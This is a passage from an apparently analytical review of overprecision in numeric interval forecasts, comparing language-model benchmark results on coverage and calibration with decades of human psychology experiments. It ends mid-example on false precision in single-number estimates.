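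Each model answered in three settings: with the question alone, with a short background text added, or with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025. The table below shows coverage for eight of the models with the search tool. The last column uses the same conversion as before.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 1.3 |
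| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% | 1.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 1.9 |

With 1,000 independent questions, chance alone can move these figures by up to about three points either way, so the order near the top is uncertain. The actual margin of error is larger because all of the questions resolved within the same five months, and one event can make many forecasts wrong at once.

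The answers to some of the questions may already have been known. One of the three published examples concerns the amount of climate finance developed countries agreed to provide by 2035, which governments had set at $300 billion a year in November 2024. Another concerns the death toll of the June 2025 Air India crash, which officials had put at 260 before September. If many questions are like these, coverage on questions whose answers were still unknown is lower than the table suggests.

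The widening factors are probably too small, because the missed values were far outside the intervals. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average interval score of 7.00 on the logarithmic scale. If its upper bounds were typically 2.7 times its lower bounds, a width of 1 in natural logarithms, misses would account for the other 6.00 points. The score adds 20 points per unit of distance between the true value and the interval, so the average distance would be 0.30 units per question, or 1.1 units per miss, since 26.4% of the intervals missed. In an average miss, the true value would then be about three times the upper bound or a third of the lower bound. Widening the intervals by half would not have caught misses of that size. The average could also come from a few very large errors among many small ones.

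### Large quantities

Coverage fell as the true values grew. Most models had coverage above 80% when the answer lay between 1 and 10. When the answer exceeded 100,000, coverage was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble with scale.

Grouping the questions by their outcomes exaggerates the pattern somewhat. Small outcomes are often counts, and an interval from 3 to 6 includes four of the whole numbers up to 10. Surprisingly high outcomes also end up in the top group, and even a calibrated forecaster would miss more of those.

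Unit errors could explain part of the rest. A model that answers 50 when the correct answer is 50,000,000 is off by a factor of a million, which adds 20 × 13.8, or 276, to its interval score on that question. Gemini 3 Pro's average score on the largest quantities was 23.7. If 8% of its answers were off by that factor, those errors would account for 22 of those points. Qin and Andriushchenko told the models in the prompt to match the units in the question, but they don't report how many answers had the wrong units.

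### Naming and raising the stated level

Qin and Andriushchenko also asked for intervals without specifying the 90% level. Coverage was 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 75.3% and 73.6% when the prompt specified it. Intervals without a stated level can't be overprecise, because there is no level to compare their coverage with. The comparison shows that asking for 90% changes these models' intervals, but any mention of probability might have had the same effect.

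A better test is to vary the stated confidence level. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave intervals at 80%, 90% and 95%, with the background text but no search. All three widened their intervals as the level rose, but not enough. Their coverage was below the stated level in every case, and the shortfall was largest at 95%.

The average interval scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved as the confidence level rose. Qin and Andriushchenko do not state whether they changed the multiplier on misses, which should be 10 at the 80% level, 20 at 90% and 40 at 95%. If the multiplier was 20 throughout, both models would have had better average scores at the 90% level if they had given their 95% intervals.

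### Reasoning effort and search

The effort test also used background text without search. Coverage at the 90% level was as follows.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose by seven points, a gain too large to attribute to chance. Its interval score also improved, from 7.45 to 6.74, so the gain did not come simply from widening its intervals. Coverage for the other three models changed by two to three points, which could be due to chance.

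Search helped the open-weight models most. Qin and Andriushchenko found smaller gains for the leading commercial models, and with search, coverage fell from at least 76.0% to 74.6% for GPT-5.1 and from at least 69.9% to 68.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. News articles may have raised these two models' confidence more than their accuracy, although differences this small could again be chance.

Coverage was about 86% when a model stopped after one round of searching and 65% when it went through five. Since the models chose when to stop, they probably searched longer on harder questions, as Qin and Andriushchenko suggest. The extra searching may not have caused the lower coverage.

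### Wider intervals on harder questions

All of the models gave relatively wider intervals when their estimates were further off, which Qin and Andriushchenko take as a sign that models adjust for difficulty. To compare quantities of different sizes, they divide both the width and the error by the true value, and this produces some of the trend by itself. Suppose a model answers 100 to 200 on two questions. If the true value is 150, the relative width is 0.67 and the relative error, measured from the midpoint, is zero. If the true value is 10, they are 10 and 14. Both relative width and relative error are larger on the second question, even though the model gave the same interval. Dividing by the model's own median would avoid this problem. Until someone does so, the evidence that the models recognize hard forecasting questions is weak.

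### Growth that suddenly stops

An interval forecast can also be wrong because its upper bound is too high. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked up to 29 models for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of future values. They scored each whole distribution with a proper scoring rule that penalizes probability placed far from the outcome, then compared the scores with an index of each model's general ability.

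More capable models made worse forecasts on 50 simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend. The rank correlation between ability and forecast quality was −0.62, compared with +0.61 on series that grew linearly before a similar crash. Correlations were also negative for real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the 2008 crisis, and hyperinflation. Those series were all chosen because their trend broke, but the correlation was also −0.41 for forecasts 20 weeks ahead on 1,339 measles outbreaks not selected this way. There was no such effect for influenza, which grew less explosively.

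The more capable models identified the exponential growth and raised their 90th percentile, but hardly changed their 10th. A 90th-percentile forecast is penalized only a ninth as much for each unit above the outcome as for each unit below it, but exponential growth makes the distances enormous. For Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices but still extrapolated the trend, giving medians about seven million times the eventual outcome.

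These intervals widened as their upper bounds rose, so the main problem is where the forecasts put their probability. General advice to widen the intervals would make the upper bounds worse. Merrill and colleagues report scores for the percentiles but not coverage, so their results don't show how often the intervals missed the true value. Telling the models which country's COVID-19 figures they were seeing made the correlation positive, but more capable models may have memorized the course of the epidemic. Naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation.

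### Tournaments and statistical forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots answer questions before the outcomes are known. Metaculus added numeric questions in early 2025, which bots answer with a full probability distribution, according to Wilson and Bash of Metaculus. Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 tournament, 31% of the questions were numeric and each stayed open for an hour and a half.

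Ten professional forecasters answered some of the same questions. On 21 numeric questions, the team of top bots scored 3.47 points better than the professionals, whereas in the second quarter of 2025 bots had scored 23.2 points worse. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The score compares the two teams but does not measure coverage, so both could be overprecise. Each team's forecast also averages its members' distributions, which makes it wider than a typical member's whenever the members disagree, so a team can be well calibrated even if every bot's distribution is too narrow.

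Statistical forecasts of regular series can come close to their stated coverage, as the intervals for growth and inflation did in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024). Results for specialized neural networks vary. Coverage for one, *$t_0$* (2026), was only about two percentage points below the stated level. Another, *TinyCast* (2026), covered 68% of outcomes with its 80% intervals, because it builds each stretch of its forecast on the median of the previous one and so does not carry forward the accumulated uncertainty. Assuming normally distributed errors, its intervals would need to be 1.3 times as wide, the same factor as for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But these systems forecast series with long records, while a language model answering a one-off news question often has no past errors to learn from.

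### Models released since mid-2026

The newest models' intervals have reached their stated coverage on one demanding task, although it involves measurement more than forecasting. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) gave models a simulated sample of an unknown material. The model could design up to four heating experiments and fit a simulator to the results before reporting three thermal properties with 95% intervals. In 38 of the 93 tasks, the simulator omitted some of the sample's physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside it, so a model could fit the data almost perfectly and still get the properties wrong.

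On those 38 tasks, coverage at the default settings was 99% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 94% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and between 20% and 38% for three open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra's coverage was high because its estimates were accurate, with a median error of about 0.2% against 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Its intervals were no wider than those of Claude Opus 5.5. One way it reduced error was to heat the samples gently, so that the missing physics had little effect.

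More reasoning raised Claude Opus 5.5's coverage from 62% to 97% at its second-highest setting, where it wrote about 13 times as much. Claude Haiku 5.5's coverage rose from 49% to 90% at its highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two of the open-weight models gained little or nothing. Telling three Claude 5.5 models to widen their intervals to allow for errors in the simulator changed neither coverage nor score. When they were instead given a description of GPT-6 Astra's strategy, their estimates improved, but their intervals also narrowed, and coverage rose by at most seven points.

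The same runs contain a possible case of intervals that were too wide. The models also had to predict the result of an experiment that they weren't allowed to run. On the tasks with missing physics, the ranges from GPT-6 Astra and the current Claude models contained that result every time. With three runs of 38 tasks, a calibrated model would miss about six times. Repeated runs are not independent, so the intervals may not have been too wide. But in these runs Claude Opus 5.5 was plainly overprecise about the material and not about the prediction, which is possible because a wrong simulator can still predict well.

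Elsewhere, there are few signs of excess caution. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) reports underconfidence in Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting agents, but as an exception. In *CausalDS* (2026), models estimated causal effects from data, and their 95% intervals again contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

### Why the results differ from earlier tests

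The studies disagree about whether models adjust to the stated level, benefit from more reasoning, or recognize difficult questions.

| Study | Higher stated level | More reasoning effort | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahaj and colleagues | Width almost unchanged | Not tested | Wider, but far too little |
| Epstein and colleagues | Coverage flat above 90% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hobor and colleagues | Not tested | No significant change in coverage | Not tested |
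| Renda and colleagues | Not tested | Almost no effect | Consistent adjustment only on health data |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Wider, but not enough | Clear gain for one model of four | Wider, partly an artefact |
| Weston and colleagues | Not tested | Large gains for Claude 5.5 models, little or none for older ones | Not tested |

Neither newer models nor search can explain the higher coverage in QuantSightBench. Claude Opus 4.5 was tested both there and in the study by Hobor and colleagues. To reach their stated level, its intervals would have had to be 3.5 times as wide in that study, but only 1.5 to 1.7 times as wide on QuantSightBench's forecasts. The gap is similar for Gemini 3 Pro. These forecasting figures come from the setting without search.

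The remaining possible explanations are the questions and the prompts. The news questions came with background text, many probably had small whole numbers as answers, and some had answers that were already public, all of which makes a high hit rate easier to achieve. Hobor and colleagues' prompt used the ambiguous term "confidence interval", while Qin and Andriushchenko's search prompt described the model as a calibrated forecaster and recommended wide intervals when it found no relevant articles. The failed hint in Weston and colleagues' test suggests that such advice has little effect by itself, at least on recent Claude models. No study has asked one model both kinds of question with the same prompt wording, so the separate effects of question and prompt remain unknown.

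Newer models are the more likely explanation for why the forecasts responded to the stated confidence level. The three models that widened their forecast intervals are much more recent than the two that Bahaj and colleagues tested, but the studies had no model in common. Asking GPT-4o-mini for forecasts at several confidence levels, or asking GPT-5.1 the exam questions, would easily resolve this.

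Effort seems to help when there is something for the model to work out. More thought can reveal that a simulator is wrong, and it may turn up reasons why a forecast could fail, but it can't supply a survey percentage that the model never learned. This would explain why Claude Opus 4.5 improved on forecasts and why there was no general gain on population statistics. Ability also matters. On the measurement tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B wrote about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 did at maximum effort, but its intervals contained only 38% of the true values.

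## Experiments on people, and direct comparisons with models

People's intervals are also too narrow. Their 90% intervals typically contain the true value 30% to 60% of the time, which overlaps with the results for language models. Psychologists have studied the causes for decades, often by changing how they ask the question while keeping the task the same. Few tests of language models do this, so the human experiments are a useful guide to how much of a low hit rate comes from how the question is asked.

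### Ranges for unfamiliar quantities

Alpert and Raiffa, in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1982), asked people for a lower and an upper quartile for each of ten quantities, such as total American egg production in 1965. The true value should fall between the two quartiles half of the time, but it did so only about 33% of the time, according to Block and Harper's summary in *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991). Alpert and Raiffa then told some people about typical overconfident answers and urged them to widen their ranges, which raised the hit rate to 43%. By the measure used for models, the ranges would have had to be 1.6 times as wide before this training, and 1.2 times as wide after it, to contain the true value half of the time.

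Block and Harper ran experiments in which students gave 50% ranges. Some students estimated things they had seen, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, and others estimated things they had not, such as the area of Singapore. The hit rate was 49% on the familiar quantities but 29% on the unfamiliar ones. The students gave wider ranges for unfamiliar quantities, but not wide enough. Their upper bound was on average 3.6 times the lower bound for these, compared with 1.7 times for familiar quantities. A printed warning against overconfidence raised the hit rate on unfamiliar quantities to 38%.

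In later experiments, other students gave 90% ranges for unfamiliar quantities. These ranges were hardly any wider and still contained the true value only about 35% of the time. If errors follow a normal distribution on a ratio scale, a person whose 50% ranges have an upper bound 3.6 times the lower bound should give 90% ranges with a ratio of about 23. The students' ratio was between 3.5 and 3.9. The 50% and 90% ranges came from different experiments, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

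### One range, two bounds or a whole distribution

In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman compared two ways of asking people for an 80% interval. One was to ask for a range that the person was 80% sure contained the true value. The other was to ask separately for a number the person was 90% sure was below the true value and a number they were 90% sure was above it. Both methods should produce the same interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, but the single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time and the separate bounds 57% of the time. The factor by which the intervals needed to be widened to contain the true value 80% of the time therefore fell from 2.5 to 1.6.

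This is likely because each separate question directs people's attention to a different possibility. To name a lower bound, for example, they have to think about why the number might be low. Hu and Simmons (2019) classify the method as an indirect way to make people consider alternatives, although they describe its benefit as slight.

In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people were overconfident when they produced ranges but underconfident when they judged numbers that others had produced. One group gave 10th and 90th percentiles for various quantities, and the resulting 80% ranges contained 52% of the true values. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged the odds that each was above the true value. Block and Harper calculate from these judgments that ranges with a stated level of 32% would have contained the true value 48% of the time.

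Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge took the judging approach further in experiments published in 2010. They divided the range of possible answers into intervals and asked people for the probability that each contained the true value, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The 90% intervals calculated from these probabilities contained the true value significantly more often than 90% intervals that people gave directly or that were formed from separate estimates of the 5th and 95th percentiles. The method kept its advantage when the researchers changed the total range and the number of intervals. This suggests that the advantage was not just the result of people putting a little probability in every interval by default, which would widen the 90% interval without any better judgment.

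Hu and Simmons found that asking people for a whole distribution usually made them more overconfident. They measured how sure people were of a prediction, such as the winner of a game, rather than the width of an interval, so both results could be right. Spreading probability over all outcomes might widen a person's interval and still strengthen their belief in the outcome they already favoured.

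Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each. Before and after each quiz, the students assigned a probability to every possible score from 0 to 10, for themselves and for another participant. The researchers paid them using a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest answers. From each set of probabilities, the researchers took the range of scores whose total probability came closest to 90%. These ranges held 90.5% of the probability on average but contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time.

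The hit rate was much higher when the students knew more, rising from 55.1% before they had seen the quiz to 85.6% after they had taken it. After the quiz, wider ranges also tended to go with larger errors, with a correlation of 0.54 for estimates of the student's own score and 0.23 for estimates of the other participant's.

The table below gives the widening needed, calculated as before.

| Study | Form of the question | Stated level | Hit rate | Widening needed |
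|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa | Two quartiles | 50% | 33% | 1.6 |
| Block and Harper | One range, unfamiliar quantities | 50% | 29–35% | 1.5–1.8 |
| Block and Harper | One range, unfamiliar quantities | 90% | 35% | 3.6 |
| Soll and Klayman | One range | 80% | 39% | 2.5 |
| Soll and Klayman | Two separate bounds | 80% | 57% | 1.6 |
| Moore and Healy | Whole distribution, before the quiz | About 90% | 55% | 2.2 |
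| Moore and Healy | Whole distribution, after the quiz | About 90% | 86% | 1.1 |

No single factor would correct all of these ranges, even for the same person and quantity. The psychologist Jon Baron drew a similar conclusion from the literature in a reply that appears in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025). He wrote that no mathematical fix would work consistently, but that some psychological ones might help a lot.

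### Narrow intervals or erratic ones

A low hit rate does not prove that a person's intervals are too narrow on average. Suppose half of someone's 90% intervals are half as wide as they should be and the other half are one and a half times as wide, so that the average width is right. If errors are normal, the narrow intervals contain the true value 59% of the time and the wide ones 99% of the time, for an overall hit rate of only 79%. The overall rate is below 90% because making an interval too narrow lowers its hit rate more than making it too wide by the same amount raises it.

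Soll and Klayman allowed for this by using each person's intervals to calculate how large an error that person expected to make, then comparing the average expected error with the average actual error. Random variation in width mostly cancels out in the averages. They found that this variation explained part of the shortfall, but the main cause was that intervals were consistently too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as necessary. At 40% of the necessary width, 90% intervals would contain the true value 49% of the time, which is close to the usual figure for people.

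Variation in width also matters much less at lower confidence levels. In the example above, 50% intervals would still contain the true value 48% of the time, so erratic widths of that kind can't explain the 33% that Alpert and Raiffa found.

### Anchoring on a best guess

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a best guess, the anchor, and adjust too little in each direction. Someone who guesses that a country imported 900,000 cars in a year might add and subtract only 300,000 to get a range.

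Block and Harper found that people who wrote down a best guess before giving a range were less overprecise than people who didn't. If anchoring were the main cause of overprecision, they should have been at least as overprecise, because writing down the guess makes the anchor more prominent. On unfamiliar quantities, writing down a guess first raised the hit rate from about 35% to 46% for 50% ranges, and from about 35% to 44% for 90% ranges. Students told only to think of a guess, without writing it down, did no better than students not told to do so.

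Other students saw somebody else's guess and moved their ranges towards it, but their hit rate was not significantly lower than that of students who saw no guess. Anchoring therefore seems to shift the centre of an interval without causing its narrow width.

The students' ratings of their own ability suggest why writing down a guess helps. On a ten-point scale, students who had just written a guess rated their ability to estimate the quantity at 3.5 on average. The average was 4.3 without any guess and 5.1 with somebody else's. Students may notice how little supports their own guess when they see it on paper, but treat another person's guess as information.

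It is unclear whether asking for a best guess first also works on language models. Renda and colleagues tried it on two models, and for each one another format was better calibrated.

### A small sample from memory

Hansson, Juslin and Winman, in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, start from the observation that people are often fairly realistic when they judge the probability of a given statement, but extremely overconfident when they produce an interval. To explain this, they propose that people recall a few similar cases and naively treat them as representative of all such cases.

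Suppose a person has to estimate the population of an unfamiliar city and recalls four comparable cities. If three of the four have more than a million inhabitants, the person might say there is a 75% chance that the unfamiliar city does too. Over many such questions, these probabilities are right on average. But the spread of four cities is usually smaller than that of all comparable cities, and their centre may be different too.

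If someone reports the lowest and highest of n random cases that come to mind, the range between them contains, on average, a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of all cases. That is 50% for three cases and 60% for four, and it takes 19 cases to reach 90%. Remembering only a few cases would therefore produce about the hit rates that psychologists find. It would also explain why people's ranges hardly widen at higher stated confidence levels, since the range cannot extend beyond the most extreme cases remembered. The perception-tunnel hypothesis for language models relies on much the same idea.

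This explanation also fits a surprising result about experts. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information-technology professionals and students at the University of California San Diego about both the industry and the university, so each group was expert on one subject but not the other. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the true values, which raised the hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowered it. These effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overprecise. If people can hold only a few cases in mind at once, an expert's greater knowledge improves the sample without making it much bigger.

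But small samples can't be the whole explanation. Moore and Healy point out that people who give a probability for every possible score don't face the same memory constraint as people who produce an interval. Their students gave probabilities this way and were still overprecise, with a hit rate of only 55% before they saw the quiz. *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation*, which tests the sampling theory against people's range estimates, describes the underlying causes as still unclear.

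### Not grasping what 90% means

People might widen their intervals if they understood how wide a 90% interval has to be. Collins, in *The three faces of overconfidence*, reports the objection that ordinary people are unfamiliar with confidence intervals. People in Block and Harper's experiments gave nearly identical 50% and 90% ranges, which supports the objection. So does an experiment in which people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated, on average, that about six contained the true value. They were still overconfident if fewer than six did, but they plainly did not believe that each interval had a 90% chance of being right.

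One remedy is to let people choose their own range and then ask how confident they are that it contains the truth. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a test in which experts gave realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess before rating their confidence. At a stated confidence of 80%, the intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, so they needed to be only about 1.3 times as wide to reach 80%. The quoted researchers describe this as a substantial improvement on earlier studies.

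Misunderstanding the confidence level explains less of the overprecision at 50%. Block and Harper chose that level partly because it is easy to explain as a range that is as likely to contain the true value as not. Their students seemed to understand this, and the results on familiar quantities suggest the same. But their ranges for unfamiliar quantities contained the true value far less than 50% of the time.

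### Whether the human figures exaggerate

The choice of questions may exaggerate people's overprecision. Few people have any reason to know how many eggs American farms produced in 1965, and most everyday estimates concern more familiar things. Moore and Healy accept that knowledge reduces overprecision, but they found that confidence exceeded accuracy on easy, medium and hard quizzes. In the earlier research they reviewed, different ways of asking for intervals changed the amount of overprecision but did not reverse it.

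Another defence is that people answer an interval question as they would in conversation. Telling a traveller that a train will arrive "some time today", for example, may be accurate but isn't useful. On this view, a person who gives a narrow range is trading some accuracy for usefulness and may privately be much less sure. That would fit the finding that people expected only six of their ten intervals to be right. It fits the quiz experiment less well, because those students never had to name a range, and reporting too narrow a distribution cost them money.

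Albert Mannes and Don Moore studied people's behaviour instead of asking them for intervals. If guessing too high is worse than guessing too low, people should guess below their best estimate, and the less sure they are, the lower they should go. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the more confident people were in an estimate, the less they adjusted it in response to feedback and to the consequences of being wrong. The researchers concluded that people are too confident in what they know, a conclusion that does not depend on how well people understand percentages.

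In *Wide of the Mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang (2015) asked people about chance events whose true probabilities could be calculated, including where a ball would land after bouncing down through rows of pegs. Compared directly with the true distributions, people's distributions were systematically too wide, with too little probability on likely outcomes and too much on unlikely ones. This result is harder to reconcile with the usual account.

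This rules out a general habit of imagining distributions that are too narrow. It also counts against the simplest version of the sampling theory, since a person who judged the peg board from a few remembered balls should usually have given too narrow a spread. But it does not overturn the evidence of low hit rates on other tasks. The peg board is uncertain almost entirely because of chance, whereas a question about egg production is uncertain almost entirely because people don't know the answer. The commuting experiment by Soll and colleagues involved both kinds of uncertainty, and people mostly failed to allow for their ignorance. The peg board result and the low hit rates would both make sense if people mainly underestimate the uncertainty that comes from ignorance.

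### Executives and ChatGPT on stock returns

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) is a published comparison of people and language models that measures the width of intervals. For about 10,000 combinations of stock and month between 1926 and 2023, the researchers showed GPT-4o up to ten years of the stock's monthly returns, without naming the company, and asked for the 10th percentile, expected value and 90th percentile of the next month's return. The 80% intervals contained the actual return 76.9% of the time.

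For comparison, they cite a survey in which American financial executives gave 80% intervals for the return on the whole stock market. The return fell within those intervals only 36% of the time. To reach 80%, the executives' intervals would have had to be 2.7 times as wide, and the model's 1.07 times as wide.

The two tasks were too different for this to show that the model judged uncertainty better. GPT-4o was given the relevant past returns, which the survey did not supply to executives. A rule that copied the 10th and 90th percentiles of those returns would have scored 79.0%, slightly better than the model. Executives in the same survey round also faced the same market outcome, so one crash could make most of them wrong at once, whereas the model's 10,000 forecasts covered 100 different months and many stocks. A fair test would show the executives the same data or ask the model about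 the market without giving it any data.

In the study, GPT-4o put too much weight on recent returns and was too optimistic, as human investors are. Its average expected return was 2.2% a month, about twice the actual average of 1.1%. On this task, however, it did not produce the narrow intervals that people do.

### The hard-easy effect

People are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In Moore and Healy's quiz experiment, students averaged 0.71 correct answers out of ten on the hard quizzes but estimated 1.50 just after finishing. On the easy quizzes they averaged 8.86 and estimated 8.64.

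This pattern requires no bias in the ordinary sense. A student who has just finished a quiz has only a rough impression of how it went, so it is reasonable to combine that impression with what one expected beforehand:

estimated score = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

Here w is the weight on the earlier expectation, which averaged 5.36 in this experiment. If impressions are right on average, the figures above imply a weight of about 17% on hard quizzes and 6% on easy ones. Any weight above zero pulls estimates towards the middle, so people overestimate on hard quizzes and underestimate on easy ones. The smaller weight on easy quizzes makes sense, because people usually know when they have got an easy question right.

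Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. On logic problems from a law-school admission test, the hardest of their ordinary question sets, the models were right 58.6% of the time and clearly overconfident. On school science questions and reading comprehension, they were mostly underconfident, except for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The study did not test people, so the comparison relies on earlier human experiments. It measured confidence in an answer rather than the width of an interval.

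Their life-expectancy test, which fixes the range and asks for the probability, is closer to an interval test. They calculated how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with question difficulty. The slope would be 1 if a model's stated confidence never changed, because each extra point of difficulty would add about a point of overconfidence, and 0 if its confidence followed difficulty perfectly.

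| Model or group | Average stated confidence | Average real probability | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.73 |
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.17 |

Claude Haiku 3 gave almost the same confidence however hard the question was, while DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its confidence almost perfectly. The reasoning models as a group were not overconfident on this test, so the overconfidence came from the chat models. Michael and colleagues compare this with the benefit people get from considering why they might be wrong. The comparison is plausible, but the two groups of models also differed in size, developer and training, so reasoning may not have caused the whole difference.

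The question format may matter here too. People can be underconfident when they judge ranges or values that somebody else has set, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, but they almost never are when they produce the range themselves. A model that is well calibrated on the life-expectancy test could still give intervals that are too narrow if it had to choose the width.

### Confidence before and after a task

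In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared people with four families of models at answering trivia questions, predicting American football games and Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Before answering, people and models estimated how many answers they would get right, and afterwards they estimated how many they had got right. Bittel describes the experiments for Carnegie Mellon University in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*.

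Both people and models tended to overestimate how well they would do. After the task, people lowered their estimates, though not quite far enough. Trent Cash gives the example of people who predict 18 correct answers, get 15 and then estimate 16. The models did not lower theirs and, if anything, became more confident. Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches on average and identified 0.93. It then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

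These are estimates of a score, so they show overestimation but don't measure overprecision. Gemini's result is also extreme. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 sketches on average, about as many as people did, and Anthropic's Sonnet models were generally less overconfident than the others. The data came from two years of successive model versions, all now well behind current ones.

In Moore and Healy's quiz experiment, students' ranges were much better calibrated when they estimated scores after the quiz than when they predicted them beforehand. Michael and colleagues propose asking models for both a score estimate and their certainty about it. Asking before and after a task would test models for overprecision and show whether their calibration also improves once they have attempted it.

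### A direct comparison of belief distributions

*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes the design of a study that would measure overprecision in people and models with the same instrument. Each respondent gives a whole distribution of beliefs. The respondent counts as overprecise if this distribution's mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the possible values from their mean, is smaller than that of the true distribution. Moore published the description on April 30, 2026, so that other researchers could forecast the outcome, and it contains no results.

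This measure has the advantage of separating width from location, so a distribution with the right spread would not count as overprecise just because it lies too high. But the measure could have missed the overprecision of the people who estimated commutes for Soll and colleagues, because they got the spread roughly right. Hit rates would therefore be a useful addition.

### Why similar hit rates do not show a shared cause

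Suppose a person and a language model both have a 50% hit rate with 90% intervals. Quite different faults could produce that hit rate, and each would affect the same respondent's 50% intervals differently. The calculations below assume normal errors, except where the fault itself determines the hit rate.

| Fault | Hit rate at a stated 90% | Hit rate at a stated 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every interval is 41% as wide as it should be | 50% | 22% |
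| The interval spans three remembered cases, whatever the level | 50% | 50% |
| The width is right, but the centre is 1.645 standard deviations too high | 50% | 16% |
| Half of the answers are known exactly, and the rest are wildly wrong | 50% | 50% |

Asking for intervals at a second confidence level would separate the faults in the first two rows. Checking whether misses fall on one side of the intervals would identify a biased centre. The last row could describe a language model answering exam questions like those Bahaj and colleagues gave two older OpenAI models.

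People and models are similar in more than their hit rates. Block and Harper's students and the older OpenAI models both largely ignored the stated confidence level and widened their intervals too little on harder material. Models also round their stated confidence, as people do. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the chat models' figures on the life-expectancy test were multiples of five, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

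Even these similarities could have different causes in people and models. A person may give a narrow range because only a few cases come to mind. A language model has no obvious equivalent of that limit, but it may have learned to give similarly narrow ranges from text that such people wrote. Such copying would have to be selective, however, since GPT-4o extrapolated stock returns much as investors do but gave nearly calibrated intervals when it had the past returns to work from.

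## Unwarranted digits in single-number answers

Language models often answer a request for a number with a point estimate and no interval. The digits are then the reader's main clue to how accurate the estimate is. A model that forecasts a silver deficit of 175 million ounces gives no range that could prove too narrow, but its figure implies more precision than "about 200 million" would.

### What the last digit implies

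Scientists and engineers read a number without a stated margin of error as accurate to within half a unit of its last digit. For example, 175 means 174.5 to 175.5, and 174.6 means 174.55 to 174.65. Final zeros are ambiguous, so 200 could mean 199.5 to 200.5, 195 to 205, or 150 to 250, depending on how many of its zeros the writer intended as significant.

Digits are a crude way to express accuracy. Each extra digit makes the implied range ten times narrower, so there is no way to signal an error of, say, 20%. The implied error also depends on the first digit, falling from 50% for an answer of 1 to about 6% for an answer of 9. The convention attaches no probability to the range, so calling a bare number overprecise requires assuming how often the truth should fall within half a unit of the last digit. A 90% interval can be tested against its stated level.

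In ordinary speech, listeners usually take a round number as approximate and a non-round one as exact. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) explains how the word "around" complicates this. A cyclist who reports "around 18 kilometres" may have rounded a distance known to the metre. Someone who gives a count as "around 18" probably doesn't know the exact count, because counts are whole numbers and have no fraction to round off.

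Language models may lack the human habit of treating round numbers as approximate. People tend to read "$51" more exactly than "$50", but the models tested in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) did not. Newer models in *CogGym* (2026) mostly took a reported laptop price of $51 literally where people did not. These experiments tested only reading, but a model that doesn't read round numbers as approximate may also not use them to signal approximation when it writes.

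### False digits from rough inputs

Arithmetic can produce more digits than its inputs support. Suppose a model estimates an orchard's apple harvest by guessing 49 trees, 8 crates per tree and 11 kilograms per crate, then multiplies them to get 4,312 kilograms. Suppose also that the error in each guess has a standard deviation of 0.3 on a natural-log scale, so each guess is within a factor of 1.35 of the truth about two-thirds of the time.

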